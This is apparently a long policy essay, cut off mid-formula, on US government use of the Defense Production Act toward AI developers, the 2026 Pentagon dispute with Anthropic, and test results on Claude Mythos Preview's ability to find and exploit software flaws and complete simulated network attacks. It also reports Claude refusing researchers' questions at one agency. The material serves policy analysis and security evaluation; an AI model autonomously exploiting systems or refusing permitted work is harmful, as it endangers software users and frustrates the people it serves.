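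The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

This interim duty covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a developer that had never tested its model for biological risk had no results on that risk to report. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that, when the duty took effect, companies had committed to a set of test categories but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

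Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they built models.

The order told Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to be covered, and set interim thresholds until it did. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A plausible reason is that biological models tend to be much smaller, and even a small model might help someone design a pathogen.

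A cluster counted if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the job would take 29 days. The threshold therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

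On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024, it proposed a rule that would replace the survey with a permanent system and change some of the technical terms.

| | Order's interim terms, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
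| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, ignoring "sparsity", a shortcut that raises a chip's rated speed |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second, within one data center | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

Four times a year, a developer over the threshold would have emailed BIS a notice of any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, giving the developer 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The duty would have applied to anyone located in the United States and to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations,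 including their foreign branches and potentially universities.

This timetable worked better for planned projects than for unexpected events. A notice due on 15 April would have listed everything planned until 15 October. But if a developer had decided on 1 May to start a run in June, BIS would first have learned of it on 15 July, after training had begun. The proposal also did not require developers to report dangerous discoveries immediately. A developer that got an alarming test result on 16 April could have waited to report it until it answered the questions that followed the July notice, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to act within 48 hours of a warning.

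BIS also added a fourth subject to the order's three: other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The bureau attributed this addition to section 4.2, but the order contains no such item. The bureau could also ask questions beyond all four subjects. An open-ended list helps an agency that does not yet know what to ask, but it makes it harder for a company to know what it will have to disclose.

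BIS's estimates implied a small burden. It estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all respondents together, and it believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even at $500 an hour, the 5,000 hours would cost $2.5 million a year.

### The cloud-customer rule

A foreign group can rent a data center to train a dangerous model, so the order's second reporting system applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning remote access to servers that the customer does not own.

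The idea predated Biden's order. President Trump signed the parent order, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. It relied on IEEPA and the national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Attackers were renting American servers, using them for theft or espionage, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out both orders. Providers with strong programs against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks on foreign customers. After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could have restricted accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a country where many attackers operated.

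Biden's order added the reports on foreign customers' AI training and extended the requirement to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Resellers would have had to verify their customers and file the same reports, and American providers would have had to stop supplying any that refused. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, a model counted only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster over the 10^20 threshold. A customer who could split the training among smaller clusters would not have met the second condition.

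The rule had critics from the start. Some respondents to an earlier notice in 2021 doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about harm to privacy, a wide range of companies and ultimately national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, shared the government's goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed solutions would not work.

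The most useful comment, Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the rule's identity checks but urged BIS to delay the AI reporting requirement until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. This seems right for customers who can choose among countries. If only American providers file reports, a foreign developer with something to hide has a good reason to rent computing power elsewhere, and the reports will mostly cover developers who weren't trying to avoid scrutiny.

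### What the companies reported, and what became of the rules

Very little is public about what the government received. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the survey as requiring companies to report every time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data. As of July 2024, LawAI had found no further official details. BIS's September proposal refers to companies that had completed the survey, so at least some appear to have responded, but it does not name them or describe any results.

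The secrecy had a legal basis in Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosing information that companies submit in confidence unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. Without such a rule, companies would be reluctant to describe their security measures. But the rule also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the survey revealed a danger or whether officials acted on the answers.

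The quarterly system never replaced the survey. President Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule.

Revoking Biden's order removed the instructions to collect reports from developers and to have cloud companies report foreign training runs. A later administration could still send developers a similar survey without a new order on AI, because section 705 remained in the statute and a 2012 executive order had delegated the power to Commerce. The identity checks for cloud companies did not depend on Biden's order because they came from one Trump had signed in 2021.

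### What a compute threshold misses

Developers can estimate training compute in advance with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the pieces of text or other data that the model trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which count as two operations here and in BIS's proposal. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

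Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 15 × 10^12 tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is below the reporting threshold. With 20 × 10^12 tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 16.7 × 10^12 tokens. The developer would have to tell the government about only the second model, although the two would probably have similar abilities.

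Any numerical threshold has this problem at the margin. A bigger weakness is that developers improve models after pretraining in ways that add little or nothing to the count. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from its data, accounts for most of those operations.

One way is further training on selected tasks. BIS tried to cover this by defining "training" to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. But if the developer of the smaller model spent 5 × 10^24 operations on these methods, the total would be 9.5 × 10^25, still below the threshold. More training could push the total over, but the proposal refers to "any AI model training run" and does not make clear whether successive stages count as one run. A different company that fine-tunes an existing model may need only a small run.

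A finished model can also do more if it is allowed to work for longer. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 10^12 parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Suppose someone gives it 100 attempts at finding a software flaw, of a million tokens each. Together, the attempts use about 2 × 10^20 operations, which is two millionths of the reporting threshold, and none of them count as training. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87 percent. The 2 percent figure is invented, and real attempts often fail for the same reason, but repeated attempts can help a great deal when the user can check whether an answer works. A web browser or the ability to run code may also let the model do things that it could not do by answering questions alone.

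The threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it can still help officials decide whom to question. Very few organizations can afford 10^26 operations, and in 2024 BIS believed that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. Once a developer crossed it, officials could have asked about post-training and test results. The rule would have missed models that never crossed it. BIS could have lowered the threshold, which would have brought in more companies, or added a trigger based on test results, which would have worked only if companies had to run the tests.

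### The policy case for and against compulsory reports

The main argument for the duty is that officials cannot judge a threat without information about it. They would have learned from the reports how many companies were planning very large runs, where the computing power was and how well each company protected its weights. Companies publish some of this voluntarily, but they choose what to include and rarely publish details that would help a thief. Because companies would have answered the same questions, officials could also have compared them and noticed any with unusually weak security.

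Supporters could also point to the low cost and to the fact that Section 4.2 neither banned training runs nor let BIS refuse or delay them. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, quotes a statement that the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology".

Opponents doubted that the government would stop at requiring reports. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, written while Biden was in office, called the order a "backdoor licensing regime" that could discourage investment and early competition. That description is wrong for section 4.2, which gave the government no power to refuse permission, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that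 systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". Another part of the order told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, deployment, publication or use of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction.

Requiring licenses instead of reports would still have taken a separate legal power, probably a new act of Congress. The reports could also have made licensing less likely if they had shown the models were less capable than officials feared.

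The risk of theft is a more practical objection. NTU warned that the order created security risks for sensitive data. The reports would have described how each company guarded its model weights and where the largest clusters were, though they would not have contained the weights themselves. A foreign intelligence service that broke into one government database could have learned the defenses of every leading American developer. The confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act would not have prevented this, because it restrains officials from publishing secrets but doesn't stop hackers. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. That was a reasonable question for a draft, but BIS needed to settle it before collecting any reports.

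The government also needed people who could understand the answers. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) warned that agencies without their own expertise would depend on the companies they oversee. The largest developers could then steer officials toward rules that new competitors cannot afford. She was writing about regulation in general, but an official who cannot independently check a company's red-team report depends on that company in the same way.

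The Defense Production Act offers a partial remedy because section 703, as LawAI noted, allows agencies to hire outside the normal civil service and pay higher salaries. Neither the hiring power nor the confidentiality rule would have made the reports useful by itself, and BIS's published cost estimate covered only the companies' time. To rely on the reports, a government would have needed to budget for secure storage and for staff who could challenge what they read.

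### The dispute over Title VII

The legal argument was about what counts as administering the Defense Production Act under section 705, the Title VII provision used for the survey. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

BIS based its case on those studies. In its September proposal, it reasoned that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and that more general models would improve their products. BIS concluded that the government needed to know who was developing such models and whether military suppliers could obtain them. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because a failure in military equipment can kill people, and whether enemies could disable or manipulate the models.

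The bureau's last argument was less convincing. It wanted results on biological weapons and self-replication so that the government could prepare the defense industry for hostile use of the models and decide whether to invest in countermeasures. That is a possible industrial purpose, but Buchanan and Raimondo had publicly described the reporting duty mainly as a safety check. A company challenging the rule could have used their statements to argue that the industrial purpose was a pretext.

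NTU considered the link to national defense too weak even for ordinary AI products. It doubted that the dangers were feasible, noting that a $5 million prize was still waiting for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the prize is no longer evidence that the danger is remote, though solving contest problems does not show that a model can help build a weapon. NTU's proposed remedies do not depend on this example. It asked Congress to define the permitted uses more narrowly, to approve new interpretations of the Act, and to put a time limit on novel uses.

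Mehra made the more detailed legal case. She accepted that the wording of section 705 is broad but argued that the phrase "enforcement or administration" limits it to the Act's purposes. In her reading, the main purpose is to ensure the supply of goods the country needs for its defense. Presidents had used the Act for military equipment, energy, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not scarce, and the order did not identify a shortage that reporting would relieve.

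Mehra added two arguments from case law. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus", or connection, between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it, not just a vague benefit to the country. She also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, because the duty could impose significant costs and delay products, and because hundreds of state bills showed how politically important AI had become.

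LawAI had already rejected the production argument in July 2024. Its lawyers regarded safety testing as part of making a sophisticated product, much like machining a part. They also had a precedent from 2018, when BIS used section 705 to survey suppliers of the C-17 military transport aircraft and devoted more than ten pages of its report to their physical and cyber security. The government had also put AI on its list of critical technologies. LawAI found it hard to imagine a court deciding that security flaws in a dangerous new technology were irrelevant to a national-security statute.

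LawAI has the better case on the production argument. The statute expressly allows studies of industrial capability, and officials cannot assess whether an industry can support the military if they may ask only how much it produces. The C-17 survey shows that the government had read the power this way before. Mehra bases her claim about the order's purpose partly on its language about fraud, discrimination and jobs, but that language does not appear in section 4.2, which refers to national defense, critical infrastructure and biological weapons.

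Her argument from the major questions doctrine also seems weak, because BIS expected the reporting duty to take a handful of very large companies 5,000 hours a year. That estimate may be too low, and she was right that preparing detailed disclosures could require specialist staff. But the proposal did not require companies to wait for approval before releasing a product, so the delays she feared could only have come from the paperwork.

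Her nexus argument is stronger, especially against the open-ended fourth subject that BIS added. The C-17 survey covered suppliers of one military aircraft at one point in time, whereas the proposed rule covered general-purpose models for as long as a company kept building them, whether or not the military wanted them. Even LawAI saw "potentially troubling issues" of executive overreach in a continuing peacetime duty to report.

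No court appears to have settled the question before Trump revoked the order. Even Mehra thought that a president could use the Act to require AI companies to reveal security vulnerabilities if the order identified a specific foreign threat and tied each demand to a concrete defense need. Under such an order, the government could probably ask how developers protect their weights from foreign spies and whether their models can find flaws in military networks. It would have more trouble justifying questions about self-replication, because the danger might come from the model itself and involve no foreign adversary.

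## The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to ask AI companies about their safety tests. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use a much stronger part of the same law to make Anthropic drop limits on how the military could use its models. It never carried out that threat, but instead labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could apply that label.

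### From a contract dispute to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recorded in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a person's involvement. Both limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

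In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (the administration calls him the secretary of war), ordered similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

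The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, AP reported. It objected to needing a supplier's permission. Michael later said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin found no other evidence for Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, but a commander would understandably dislike having to make such a call.

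On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept the new terms. If Anthropic did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The same day the Pentagon's chief spokesman repeated the deadline but mentioned only termination and the supply-chain label, which AP took as a sign that officials were backing away from the DPA.

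At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its email. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and told him they were "very close".

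### What Title I would have allowed

Biden's reporting duty rested on Title VII, which gets the government information. Hegseth's threat pointed to Title I, which lets the government tell a company what to supply. The day after the meeting, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality of an order would depend on what exactly the Pentagon demanded. (He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in one of its lawsuits.)

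Agencies routinely use Title I's priority power, including for software. Here it would have put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers for the same product, which would not have helped because the Pentagon wasn't waiting behind them.

Hegseth would have needed the Defense Production Act's powers to compel a contract and to allocate services. The act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented that presidents have rarely used it since. Judges have therefore had few chances to rule on its limits.

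**The same model on new terms.** If the order had left Claude unchanged and removed only the two prohibitions, the government would have said it was asking for an existing product with the same weights and abilities. DPA regulations let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could also have relied on the allocation power and made removing the prohibitions one of its conditions.

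Anthropic would have answered that its usage terms are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. On that view, the Pentagon was demanding a new product. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the Act's broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

Lin's later findings help the government on this point. The restrictions existed only in the contract, so deleting them would not have altered the software. But the findings also make it less clear why the Pentagon needed the order. It already had a model that Anthropic could neither monitor nor switch off, so the main practical gain would have been protection from a breach-of-contract claim.

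Developers restrict the use of their models through contracts and also by training the models to refuse some requests. If Claude had refused a task that the new terms permitted, the Pentagon might have demanded a version retrained without those safeguards. That looks much more like a new product, and the regulations say that a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless Commerce directs otherwise.

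Two federal agencies, including FEMA, have read the Act to cover goods that a company does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks it would cover them only if Congress had clearly said so, which it didn't. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Retraining Claude could fit that definition, though a court might doubt that Congress meant it to override a company's objections to changing its own product.

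The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request because the FBI wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The ruling helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law for filling gaps, whereas the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies.

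Rozenshtein thinks the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, also favors a narrow reading of the DPA. But only three justices applied the doctrine in the tariff case, and the DPA is more explicit about directing the economy than the tariff statute was about taxes. The doctrine would be a better defense against forced retraining than against new contract terms.

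Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would also raise a First Amendment problem. If a developer's training choices resemble an editor's choices, ordering Anthropic to remove Claude's objections to autonomous weapons would compel it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices were skeptical about how far that protection extends, and nobody knows whether it covers training a model.

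Past uses of the DPA offer little support for either demand. Presidents have used it to keep gas and electricity flowing to California's utilities, to get food and housing units to Puerto Rico quickly after Hurricane Maria, and to speed up production of baby formula in 2022. The companies supplied the kinds of goods they normally sold. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

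If the government had issued the order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and asked a judge within days to block the order temporarily. But the government never issued it, so no court has ruled on how Title I applies to AI. Rozenshtein suspected that the uncertainty was useful to Hegseth, who only needed a threat credible enough to change the company's behavior.

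### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate procurement laws, and the company challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
| First ruling | Injunction against the government, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
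| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Latest known step | In August, the government's appeal against the injunction was on hold | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Lin held that a supplier who openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum by Michael, the negotiator, dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth's post. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model and that the military and its cloud providers test every new version before installing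 it.

The government then dropped the claim about mid-operation interference. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes, and that the government could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The government won on one claim, because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority for his order to the agencies. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remains free to stop buying Claude.

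She counted the DPA threat as evidence against the government, since officials who want to compel a company to supply something essential can hardly believe that it will sabotage the product. That inference isn't conclusive, because a government that depends on a supplier it distrusts has a reason either to take control of the supply or to drop the supplier. But the Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of sabotage.

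The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during an active conflict. In September, Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says they required only a reasonable finding of risk, whatever the supplier's motives. The judges noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as requiring the same malice as section 3252.

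Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency involved, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned one use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

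The two courts can both be right about their statutes, but their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because the D.C. Circuit rejected free-speech and due-process claims arising from the same events. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that, in practice, the government needed to win in only one court. Contractors that build Claude into their Pentagon work still face the exclusion.

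The D.C. ruling may matter for the DPA too. Steptoe reports that the majority would resolve ambiguities in the 2018 law in the government's favor because national security is at stake. Anthropic's arguments about Title I depend on the opposite principle, that an unclear statute should not support a sweeping order. If other judges took the majority's approach to the DPA, an order to supply Claude on new terms would be much easier to defend.

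On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government answered that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of the start of December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

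### Who decides what the military may do

The government's supporters see this as a question of democratic control, because voters elected the president who appointed the secretary, but did not elect Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

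Michael made a similar point about contractors in a television interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reposted. He argued that many companies in the military's supply chain develop weapons, so a tool they are not allowed to use for weapons is a risk to that chain. The bans he described, on weapons development and battlefield management, are much broader than the two restrictions in Lin's findings.

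The argument from democratic control is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. The argument supports compulsion only if no other vendor will do, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many others. It also gives the executive too much power, because Congress is elected too and has not set substantive rules for military AI. Until it does, the officials who want to use the system will have wide discretion over what counts as "lawful". Rozenshtein thought that with such rules Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the threat would never have arisen.

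Critics worry more about what other developers will learn from the case. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials from administrations of both parties told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". That somewhat overstates the danger, since most safeguards have nothing to do with the military. But a company deciding whether to restrict a dangerous use now has to consider that a government customer may treat the restriction as a security threat.

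### A demand for use, with no new information

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove a precaution, whereas people who want emergency powers over AI usually imagine officials ordering a developer to slow down or add precautions. Title I lets officials try either, because "national defense" covers whatever the president can plausibly connect to it. Biden's use of the Act to require safety reports slightly weakened Anthropic's position, since the company could no longer easily argue that the Act doesn't cover AI.

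This is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on existing emergency or defense laws to make AI safer. A new statute that only allowed the government to halt or restrict a specified danger would not have authorized Hegseth's demand, but it would not have prevented the designation either. When one law fails, the government can try another, and in June it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

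The dispute offers little evidence about whether advanced AI is itself an emergency. Nobody declared one, and the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more because it considered the model valuable. The government was not seeking information, either. A Title I order would have changed what the military could do with Claude without revealing how Anthropic had trained the model, what it had found in safety tests, or how well it protected the weights.

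Better information would have helped the Pentagon, however. Its memorandum relied heavily on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and Lin found that the company could easily have corrected that belief. The Pentagon could have shown Anthropic the memorandum and waited a week for a reply with little risk to security, since it had already decided to keep using Claude for months.

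## Claude Mythos Preview and the evidence on catastrophic misuse

On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after the Pentagon's deadline passed, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

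Before Claude Mythos Preview, people who called AI an emergency had relied mostly on scenarios and expert opinion. Now they could cite test results on cyberattacks. Anthropic, a leading developer, was holding back the model because of those results, and a British government institute soon confirmed some of them. There is less evidence on biological weapons, and it is much less clear.

### What Anthropic found, and why it limited access

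A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. They had both models try to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On a set of about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview found ways to take full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 found none.

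Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. They were engineers at an AI company, so their result doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could do, but it suggests that exploiting software flaws is starting to require less expertise.

Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically for hacking. They attributed its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any company that builds a good enough programming assistant will also build a capable hacking tool, and a rule aimed only at models trained for hacking would cover few models.

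The team expected powerful models to favor defenders in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools had. But they worried that attackers might gain more in the short run if developers released such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, it extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, it was offering its most capable models to vetted security professionals in three tiers of access.

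### What Project Glasswing fixed

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 percent.

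About two months earlier, Anthropic had counted 421 patches, so maintainers were fixing roughly 100 flaws a month. At that pace, the other 4,458 would take more than three and a half years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check may describe flaws that aren't real. Users also remain vulnerable to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

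The flaws' severity ratings depend on who assigns them. In Carlini and colleagues' early sample of 198 reports, outside contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude 89 percent of the time. By May, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed that rating for 62 percent. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Maintainers know how people use their software, though they may also be inclined to play down flaws in their own work.

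Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the company withheld details and just said "trust us". Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check later that it hasn't changed the details, but this doesn't help anyone who has to judge the danger now.

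### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates people would need 20 hours to complete it.

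The testers gave Mythos Preview network access and directed it to attack. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between three and six. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation includes industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before.

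Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. They had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This limit is important, but a school or small hospital whose network resembles the simulated ones could still be vulnerable.

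AISI also tracks how quickly models improve, using a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes with a given reliability, here 80 percent. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

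H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

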